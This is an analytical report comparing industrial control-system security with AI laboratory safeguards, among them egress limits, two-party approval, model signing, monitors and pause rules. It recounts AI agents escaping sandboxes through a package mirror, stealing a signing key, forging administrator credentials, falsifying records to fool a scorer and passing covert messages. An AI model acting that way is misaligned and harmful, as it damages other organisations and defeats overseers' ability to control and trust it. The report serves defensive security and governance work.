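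An evaluator inside the company might have noticed the agents' activity, though OpenAI's own staff saw it on 27 June and let the run continue. METR's six days at OpenAI afterwards are better evidence for outside scrutiny. They produced what Willison calls "a bunch of interesting new details", above all the number of agents that had joined in, even though OpenAI had already published its own findings and given a conference talk about the incident.

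METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern in the field and prompted calls for regulation. But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence that it could not discuss.

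Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The METR team therefore knows things that a competitor or a foreign government would value, and can remember them even if they use company laptops. OpenAI's terms include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably address part of this risk by limiting what assessors can do next.

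### Which restrictions make access safer

Critics of OpenAI's programme think it restricts assessors too much. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

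Giving outside assessors access to Slack would create a security risk, because employees also discuss matters unrelated to an assessment there, and an intruder who took over one assessor's account could read everything. But an assessor with access might have learned about the alert of 27 June from informal messages. OpenAI could reduce the risk by opening only the channels about the systems under assessment.

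Other restrictions do less for security. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, though it will test at least one. This could keep a model's existence or abilities from competitors, but it does not make the model harder to steal. The public would learn nothing from Transluce about a model like the one behind most of the July attack. The OpenAI board committee that oversees safety will still receive the full findings. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

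Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale's researchers said that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. An assessment that cannot reach a conclusion still exposes whatever the assessors see, so access that is too narrow can create a security risk without yielding enough scrutiny to justify it.

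People on site probably add little exposure. Anthropic's six METR evaluators are few compared with the thousands who, by Lindner's estimate, could use Mythos Preview, and they work on equipment that Anthropic supplied. No public report describes an intrusion through an embedded evaluator, but the programmes are too new for that to be strong evidence of safety. In 2026, the known problems came from a key on a personal server, misfiled data on an evaluator's own systems and, if Bloomberg is right, a vendor's environment. Laboratories could remove much of that risk by moving the most sensitive tests onto their own premises. If they cut evaluators off instead, they would lose the people who found out what OpenAI's agents had been trying to do.

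## Isolation, access and write protection: what carried over

Moving sensitive tests onto a laboratory's own premises helps much less if an intruder who gets inside can go anywhere. Industrial operators try to prevent this by dividing their networks, sending remote access through monitored gateways, setting rules for contractors' equipment, and locking controllers against reprogramming. AI laboratories have versions of most of these controls, but almost everything outsiders know about them comes from the laboratories' own publications.

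### Zones and the connections between them

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. An owner following it groups equipment into zones of devices with the same security needs. Links between zones are called conduits, and the owner decides what traffic each one may carry. Office computers, control equipment and safety controllers belong in separate zones. An owner who cannot separate the safety controllers has to treat the combined zone as safety-related.

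The evidence for zones comes mostly from incidents. The attackers behind TRITON reached the refinery's safety controllers through a poorly separated network, while the computers that Dragonfly entered at a Kansas nuclear plant had no direct connection to the control equipment. The comparison suggests that zones help but does not prove it, because it is unclear whether Dragonfly tried to go further.

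In AI, the usual starting point is a scale of five security levels from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each level corresponds to a more capable class of attacker than the one before. According to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the top two levels are meant to withstand highly sophisticated attackers, including states. The IEC 62443 levels, numbered 1 to 4, are a separate scale. RAND also pointed out that companies usually need their models to be available online, which limits how far they can isolate them.

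Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the highest security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design has a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" for the systems that read the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single facility and has no network link to any other enclave.

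This looks much like zones and conduits, but the draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its controls mainly from a general NIST catalogue and from US rules for rooms that hold classified material. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), also a draft, starts from earlier work on supercomputers. The resemblance to industrial practice may therefore owe more to a similar problem than to direct borrowing. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the Thiergart draft, but it notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement is therefore not evidence that either company adopted the design.

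OpenAI isolated its test sandboxes before July 2026, but agents got around this through the shared package mirror. OpenAI concluded that blocking a job's direct internet access is not enough when the job can reach other services that have access. Its August plan restricts outgoing connections to approved destinations. It bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web content to jobs that need it. Two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, are meant to keep jobs contained if one layer fails.

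The plan is closer to IEC 62443 than the old arrangement because it covers both the zones and the services that connect them. But the cached web service is still a conduit, and a flaw in it could have the same effect as the flaws in the mirror. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services. It is unclear how much of this was in force by August, because OpenAI lists the measures as "changes made" but describes several as still under way. No public incident has tested the measures since.

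### Limits on outgoing data

Some plants use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. They usually install it so that sensor readings can leave but commands cannot enter. A laboratory that fears theft would prefer to let data in but not out, but a model is useless if its answers can't leave. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes diodes as part of a purpose-built facility for running trained models.

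A less drastic option is egress control, which limits how fast data can leave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for it in 2024. Model weights are much larger than most valuable data, such as emails or source code, so a strict enough cap might prevent their theft even if an attacker fully controlled the servers.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and the limit is 10 megabits per second. Copying the weights would take 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The same limit would let through about 1.25 million characters of plain text every second, which is plenty for many research uses. A service that sends images and video to millions of customers would need far more bandwidth, and at 1 gigabit per second, copying the weights would take less than two and a half hours.

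*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker could also compress the weights first. The defenders might then have much less than nine days.

A nine-day delay also helps only if someone notices the copying in time. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, and the thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks. A nine-day copy of the weights could have finished in either period. A laboratory therefore needs an alarm for unusual transfers as well as a limit, and preferably a system that cuts them off automatically.

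The limit does not protect small secrets. A four-kilobyte signing key would leave in about three milliseconds. To make that theft take nine days, the laboratory would have to slow the connection to one bit every 25 seconds, which would also stop all useful traffic. RAND made a similar point about a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that someone can pass on some valuable research techniques in a brief conversation.

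Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the keys that protect data on AI chips in a dedicated part of the chip that the host computer cannot read. An intruder who controls the host might still be able to make the chip use a key, but could not copy the key for use elsewhere.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" egress limits around its weights. It expected to lower them over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to copy a model before being detected, which implies that the first limits were not strict enough to ensure this. Anthropic has not published the rates, and no known theft attempt has tested them.

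Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. To keep that data small, they suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers cross the boundary, or sending only summaries of results. They say the laboratory needs other controls if the outputs are still too large.

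### A monitored gateway and a second approver

In the industrial version, a remote engineer connects to a gateway, which checks their identity and then connects them to the controller. The controller never accepts traffic directly from the internet, and owners can monitor one route instead of every controller. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury recommend this for utilities and also suggest keeping a list of the workstations that may connect.

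The evidence for gateways comes mainly from incidents where there were none. In 2026, attackers used rented servers against US utilities. A gateway that admitted only known workstations would have refused those servers, although the attackers could still have tried to steal an engineer's credentials or take over a workstation on the list. The agencies give no figures comparing utilities with and without gateways.

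Concentrating traffic in one place also makes that place a more valuable target. OpenAI's package mirror was in effect a gateway for software, and a single flaw in it gave internet access to agents in many sandboxes. OpenAI now plans independent firewalls behind the gateway, which reduce this risk because an attacker would have to defeat both the gateway and a firewall.

The nearest counterpart for access to weights is two-party authorization. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account would still have to deceive or compromise someone else. This goes further than a typical gateway, which checks who is connecting but not whether they have a good reason.

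The rule has two likely weak points. People who approve many similar requests may stop reading them, much as the refinery's operators stopped paying attention to alarms about controllers in program mode. The rule also covers only employees, but the software that trains and runs models has to read the weights constantly, so an intruder who takes over one of those programs may never need to ask for permission.

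Anthropic partly addresses the second problem by requiring extra reviews of some code changes in sensitive repositories. It uses Claude to help review routine changes so the extra work does not slow engineers much. This seems sensible for minor edits, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to mislead an AI reviewer.

Anthropic designed these measures, part of a set of more than 100, against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It explicitly left out sophisticated insiders and state attackers who target the company. Anthropic did not claim that the measures, even if they all worked as intended, would stop a group like the one behind TRITON. No published incident has tested the two-party rule. The reported use of Claude Mythos Preview by outsiders in April 2026 did not test it, because as far as is known they never reached the weights.

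The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses many of the same issues. Companies that sign it commit to defining which attackers their security should withstand. For unreleased weights, the code recommends a register of every device that stores them, strict limits on which people and programs can access them, and limits on how much data those programs can output. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, but signing does not show which controls a company uses.

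### Vendors and portable devices

The NERC CIP standards are mandatory security rules for companies that run the high-voltage electricity grid in the United States and much of Canada. At the more important sites, a utility must be able to see which vendors are connected remotely and disconnect them. Before a contractor plugs in a laptop, the utility must check how the contractor protects it from malware. Staff may use USB drives only where the utility has authorised it, and must first scan them on a separate computer.

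The reason for the rules on portable devices is well established. Jeffries and colleagues note that removable drives carried Stuxnet into networks with no outside connection. There is less evidence that the checks work. Antivirus companies did not know about Stuxnet in its early months, so a scan would probably have missed it then. Auditors who confirm that a utility scans its drives learn little about whether the scans would stop a new attack.

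AI laboratories now apply a stricter version of the laptop rule to some evaluators, who must use equipment the laboratory supplies. Their requirements for other partners are less clear. In 2025 Anthropic listed controls that partners must match when they host its models, including multi-factor login, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access. If Bloomberg's account of the Mythos Preview incident is right, these requirements either did not cover the vendor or failed there, and Anthropic has not said which.

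The NERC rule on seeing and ending vendor sessions would have been relevant in that case, since the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic could presumably have cut the vendor off at any time, but it would first have had to know someone was misusing the connection.

Outside data may be a laboratory's closest equivalent to an unknown USB drive. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all of it in a physically separate staging area, scanning it for attempts to poison or manipulate a model, and having people review at least a sample of what the scanner flags. They concede that no existing scanner is reliable against a sophisticated attacker. The separation would still help by keeping data out of training runs until someone had looked at it.

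Their design also brings back portable drives, because the enclaves have no network link to one another and a strict limit on outgoing data. Staff would have to move a large set of weights between buildings on encrypted drives. A thief who took a drive would avoid the nine-day wait, so the protection would depend on the encryption and on the people carrying the drive. The draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that hold this equipment, which makes it harder for one insider to remove a drive.

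### The mode switch

A mode switch in the run position blocks remote reprogramming. The FBI and its partner agencies advise owners to move the switch out of this position only to make an update and to return it immediately. They also advise checking the project file first, because the switch also protects a malicious program. Some controllers instead have a software setting that limits who can program them remotely.

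Many switches have a third position, "remote", that lets engineers change the mode over the network. Jeffries and colleagues described it in 2022 as acceptable for normal operation, but the 2026 advisory accepts it only during updates. The newer advice is better because an attacker with the programming software could use the remote position much as an engineer would.

The best evidence for the switch comes from the refinery, where the attackers loaded malware onto controllers whose keys were in the program position. There seems to be no published case of a key in the run position stopping an attacker, perhaps partly because a failed attempt leaves the owner with little to investigate or report. The switch protects against alteration, but it does not stop anyone from copying the project file.

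Write protection transfers poorly to training because training changes the weights. The training program writes new values at every step, often for weeks or months, so a lock on the weights would stop it. A laboratory could instead lock the training program. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, only tested and signed code can run inside a weight enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. This would block an unauthorised training program, but an approved one would still train the model on any poisoned data it was given.

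A finished checkpoint suits write protection much better. Nobody needs to change the file after training ends, since any later fine-tuning can produce a new one. The laboratory can keep it in storage that prevents overwriting or deletion for a fixed period. As with a project file, staff should inspect the checkpoint before they lock it, though they can't read weights the way an engineer reads a program.

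The laboratory has to protect the setting that determines which checkpoint the servers load, as well as locking the checkpoint file, because an attacker could leave the genuine file untouched and change the setting. Storage locks are also usually software, so someone with a sufficiently powerful administrator account might be able to remove them, whereas a remote attacker cannot turn a physical key, whatever account they have taken over.

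RAND's proposed data centres come closest to putting a whole system in the run position, because their software is fixed and few people can enter the building. RAND says companies could build them today with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its published plans that it uses data diodes or a physical write lock on weights. Anthropic uses physical security keys, but these verify who is asking for access and do not block changes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company's work on isolated environments had not focused on corresponding physical controls, and added a goal for the physical security of its data centres. Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so it may have undisclosed protections.

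### How much outsiders can confirm

| Control | Who describes it | Tested by a known incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval for weights at Anthropic | Anthropic only | No |
| Egress limits at Anthropic | Anthropic only | No |
| Security requirements for Anthropic's partners | Anthropic only | Possibly, in April 2026 |
| Two-layer isolation at OpenAI | OpenAI only | Not since the August plan |
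| Laboratory-supplied devices for evaluators | The laboratories and Transluce | No |

Some outsiders have seen more than the public has. Anthropic reports that third-party auditors reviewed an early design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements. It also says it holds several security certifications that require audits. This makes it more likely that the controls exist, but the audit reports are not public, and Anthropic is again the only source cited here for what the auditors found. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings about the July intrusion and advise on improvements. Neither task confirms that the new isolation works.

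The companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, since exact limits and network layouts would help an attacker. But they could let an outside evaluator try to get past a control and publish only whether the control held. OpenAI plans to have its models regularly attack its research environments, and the results would be more convincing if someone outside the company could report them.

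### Whether isolation slows research too much

Strict isolation slows researchers, who constantly try new code, install packages and move data between machines. A laboratory that falls behind its competitors may lose the money and influence it needs to make its models safe. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company listed a very small research environment with isolated networks and limited remote connections as a possible project in February 2026. By April it had begun exploring a prototype, partly to measure the effect on productivity.

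By May, after early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It postponed the experiment to work on broader security improvements first. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test the cost, but it did not publish the results. It plans to put systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future".

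The usual reply is that laboratories need not isolate everything equally. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, AI models could run most research experiments outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments, using code that people have not fully reviewed. Only work that needs direct access to the weights would face the strictest rules. Anthropic's plan to begin with finished models fits this approach, because a finished model needs fewer changes than one in training.

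This reply is fairly convincing for running models and less so for training them. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training one model across several sites may be impossible if staff have to carry the data between enclaves. Like OpenAI's July tests, the experiments outside the enclaves would also involve capable models running unreviewed code in a sandbox. An air gap around the whole network would make it much harder for such a model to reach another company, but the model might still attack systems inside the network. The draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models.

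Laboratories may not be able to wait until they know the exact cost, because secure buildings and chips with the necessary protections take years to plan and produce. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to start on those parts now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach the highest security level within six months of deciding to. A laboratory could postpone most of the restrictions on its researchers until then, but it would have to pay for much of the construction before knowing whether it was needed.

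## Signatures, known-good copies and shutdown: what carried over

Even a well-isolated laboratory has to let in software and data, which may carry something harmful. Industrial operators also limit this risk by checking who released a piece of software, comparing equipment with a trusted copy, letting safety controllers stop a dangerous process, and reporting attacks so that others can prepare. AI laboratories have adopted parts of all four practices, in several cases only after an incident.

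### What a signature proves

A code signature proves only that the holder of the publisher's private key signed that exact file, which anyone with the matching public key can confirm. It doesn't show how the publisher made the file. A signature made with a stolen key also looks the same as one made by the publisher, which is why OpenAI replaced its certificates twice in the spring of 2026.

A provenance attestation covers an earlier stage by recording which build system made a package and from which source code. Signing a model is more complicated because a model consists of several files, including the weights and configuration. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for a signed list of every file and its digital fingerprint. If anyone changes a file afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches the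 one on the list.

| Record | What a valid check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on software | Someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file | How the publisher built it, and whether the key was stolen |
| Provenance attestation | This build system made the package from this source | Whether someone had tampered with the source or the build |
| Signed model file | These are the files that the signer approved | What the model will do |

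A developer can also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a test. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, points out in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that a recipient still has to decide whether to trust the signer. It recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. It also recommends checking the signature again just before loading the model.

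### An accurate record of a compromised build

The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations because TanStack's own build system had made them. SLSA is a framework that grades how well build systems resist tampering, and its *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) clarifies that the records npm produces meet Level 2, not Level 3 as several reports said. Level 2 requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot interfere with one another or reach the signing key. TanStack's build system met neither of these additional requirements, and the attackers exploited both gaps.

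SLSA concludes that a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack. The framework's maintainers have an interest in saying so, but the argument is convincing because the missing requirements closely match what the attackers did. Level 3 would not help if a project's maintainers had accepted malicious code into the source, because the build system would still build the package from that code.

The packages did come from the expected build system, so customers could not have caught the problem by checking which build system produced them. A better clue was that both build runs that published the malware had failed. An alert for packages published by failed runs might have exposed the attack within minutes, though StepSecurity found it within 20 minutes anyway. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) criticises the common assumption that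 "it came from the real publisher" implies "it does what it claims."

Provenance should be more useful when an attacker has stolen a maintainer's account, as with Axios, because a package uploaded by hand may lack the usual record. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a setting in pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a survey of npm malware had earlier evidence to compare. The attackers could have got 15 of 17 flagged malicious releases past the setting by adding evidence of origin. The setting also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing. Fourteen of those failures were caused by a single genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

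Signing has carried over for software, but its use for model weights is largely unknown. OpenAI signs its applications and began checking the provenance of outside packages after the Axios compromise. Its August plan for securing research systems does not mention signing checkpoints, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Engineers from Google and NVIDIA helped write the model-signing format, but this does not show that either company checks a signature every time it loads a frontier model.

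Signatures could also have protected the test programs that OpenAI's agents tried to replace in July. If each machine had accepted only images signed by the benchmark's developers, storing their own image under a trusted name would not have been enough for the agents to succeed. They would also have needed the developers' key, which would have had to be kept out of their reach. The mirror would have been a bad place to keep it, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that on 13 July agents obtained the mirror's own signing key and forged administrator credentials with it.

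### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Pinning a package to an exact version protects against changes made after a review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an add-on for AI agents relied on an outside package without specifying its version. When someone reviewed the add-on, the package was harmless or did not exist yet, so no reviewer could have found the malware. The package's author could later publish a malicious version, which the add-on would install without any change to its own files. Pinning would have prevented this with almost no effort.

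A pinned package also stays the same when its maintainers fix a flaw. Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive, told ReversingLabs, a security company, that pinning "slows your response when a legitimate vulnerability is disclosed". A waiting period is a compromise that lets versions change but gives other people time to find malware in a new release.

The evidence for waiting is fairly good. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of ten attacks examined by William Woodruff, an early advocate of the idea, had a window of less than a week. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases. Both results probably overstate how well waiting works, because researchers can only study attacks that somebody discovered, which leaves out any backdoor that has gone unnoticed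 for years.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that waiting does little against dormant backdoors or compromised build systems. The second exception seems too broad, because TanStack's build system was compromised and a one-day wait would still have kept the malicious packages out. Waiting helps if someone notices the malware in time, which depends only partly on how the attacker published it.

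Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period cannot distinguish a malicious release from an urgent fix. This is true, but a controller's mode switch is worth using even though it cannot tell a malicious program from a good one. Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security tools, accepts that a short wait can be a reasonable safety net.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted Dependabot's optional waiting period in its first ten months. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. More than half of the projects that gave security as their only reason were responding to a warning from an automated checking tool, which suggests that defaults and prompts matter a lot. Since April 2026,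 pnpm has waited one day by default. According to blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code*, npm has a similar setting but leaves it off.

OpenAI's own waiting period was not in force on the laptops that installed the TanStack malware, so whether it works in practice is unknown. A laboratory could avoid this kind of gap in its test environments by enforcing the wait on the package mirror, which would cover every sandbox at once.

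### Comparison with a known-good copy

The FBI and its partner agencies tell utilities to look for unauthorised changes by using the manufacturer's checking tools and by visually comparing the running program with a known-good copy. Even without a clean copy, an engineer who understands the process may spot an instruction that does not belong, such as one that overrides a safety limit.

Nobody can do the same with weights. A matching fingerprint shows that a checkpoint is the file the laboratory saved, but not what the model will do, and the tools for detecting tampered models are too unreliable to make up for this. A laboratory's trusted checkpoint is therefore "known" only in that the laboratory knows where it came from.

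A model's backup is harder to check than a controller's. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury advise owners to keep backups offline and to check them for malicious logic before restoring them. An owner who skips the check may reinstall the attacker's program. A competent engineer can at least inspect a controller's backup, but a laboratory that restores an old checkpoint has to rely mostly on tests of the model's behaviour and records of its training.

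OpenAI had a version of this problem in July. It rebuilt the package mirror, which restored the software to a good state but did not change what the model had learned in training while the message board was open. OpenAI kept testing that model, and notes that the agents that found a new way to leave messages had this training history.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint might have helped, but it is hard to say which one. Agents first wrote their own file to the mirror in April, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents rose gradually over one of the training runs behind the research model, so there may have been no single point at which the model turned bad. Fingerprints would not have helped to choose a checkpoint, since every checkpoint would have matched its recorded fingerprint.

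OpenAI eventually made a useful comparison by measuring how often the model cheated at different stages of training. This is probably the closest a laboratory can get to reading the program, but it only works for behaviour that someone thinks to measure. OpenAI made its measurements after the intrusion, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from the investigation.

### Automatic trips and the 30-minute rule

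A safety controller acts without human approval. After July 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that moves in this direction but keeps people in charge. Monitors read a model's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

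The new rule makes doubt a reason to pause a run. On 27 June, responders saw agents misusing the mirror and advised that the run could continue. The rule might not have stopped that run, because the responders were not especially puzzled. They had traced the activity to a hacking test, and someone who thinks a test explains all the activity may mark the alert as harmless. Schneider's specialists made a similar mistake with the refinery's infected controller.

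Speed is another difference. If the alert and the decision each take the full half hour, an agent could have about an hour to act. A response within an hour would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, if OpenAI is right that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier. But on 26 June, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents obtained an administrator's credential and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes, so a person following the rule could easily have been too late.

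OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond quickly, which would be closer to an automatic trip. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In August OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model it had not yet released.

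OpenAI has therefore adopted a weaker form of the industrial control. Its August plan gives no figures on how often staff have paused anything or how often the alerts are wrong, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rule holds. A safety controller is easier to judge because engineers can simulate a dangerous pressure and see whether the valve closes.

### Safe states for tests, training and services

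Engineers decide in advance what a safe state is for each process. For a test run, stopping the model is a good start because nobody outside the laboratory depends on the result, but it does not undo what the model has already done. Stopping OpenAI's test would not have removed the accounts and add-ons its agents had left on the mirror by early July. A safe state for a test should include cancelling the credentials the model could reach and isolating the machines it used.

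Stopping a training run is also technically simple, since developers save checkpoints regularly and can resume from one. Deciding whether to resume is harder, because pausing does not correct a model that has been rewarded for breaking rules. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which is safer than leaving them available for the next experiment.

A deployed service is more like a water system, because people may be harmed when it stops. A hospital or a software company could depend on the model for work in progress. Instead of shutting the service down, the provider could return to an older model, block the affected account, or switch off the model's access to tools while leaving it able to answer questions. None of these is safe in every case. An older model may have the same flaw, and blocking one account does not help if the problem affects all of them. Providers would do well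 to choose among these options before an alert, since half an hour is little time to work out which customers cannot manage without the service.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm during a test might waste a few hours of computing and some staff time. The total depends heavily on how many runs the monitor watches. If it watches 50,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 5,000, staff would receive ten false alarms a day and, at half an hour each, spend five hours dismissing them. They would probably get faster with practice, partly because they would check less carefully.

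Long pauses in training are much more expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August and that the company described the cost of its new safeguards as "great". Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. Both pauses followed real incidents, but they show why a laboratory might hesitate to stop a large run over an uncertain alert.

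Monitoring costs money even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. That seems acceptable for a company whose agents broke into another company's systems, but a competitor that skipped monitoring could run more experiments on the same machines.

Plants accept some unnecessary shutdowns because failing to shut down when needed could cause an explosion, and they reduce the number by having several processors vote. A laboratory could similarly require two monitors to agree before it automatically stops a large training run. This would work only if the monitors failed for different reasons, since two copies of the same model reading the same transcript might both miss a falsified record.

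### Advisories and company disclosures

When attackers target industrial equipment, government agencies often publish what they learn from several victims in one advisory. The 2026 advisory on US utilities lists the affected products, the internet addresses that attackers used and the months they used them, so other owners can search their own records for the same addresses. When the FBI and its partners updated the advisory in July, they marked the material added since April. They did not name the victims, which may encourage utilities to come forward but makes it harder for the public to judge how well a particular utility responded.

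Laboratories' disclosures are almost the reverse. OpenAI named itself and described its mistakes in detail, including the alert that staff had dismissed. Its account is more useful than most advisories for understanding why an incident happened. But OpenAI chose what to include and published it on 26 August, more than five weeks after discovering its agents' role. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that nobody required the company to disclose so much.

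The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. METR has some stake in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the work. Still, its investigation at OpenAI is a good argument for the proposal, because it corrected the companies' explanation of what most agents were looking for.

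### What the law requires

The United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy research institute IAPS. Some states have set their own requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

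Under California's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the July intrusion, so it would most plausibly fall under the category covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents did falsify records to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially greater risk.

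New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, a company should send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, or two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

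The code counts the five days from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, well within the deadline. But the attack had been over for a week by then, and only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened that delay.

These reports also go to governments, and other laboratories may never see them. California plans to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, which is far too slow for a laboratory that runs the same vulnerable software. In July, JFrog's update would have been of more practical help to such a laboratory, because it fixed flaws that OpenAI had reported and was available to every customer.
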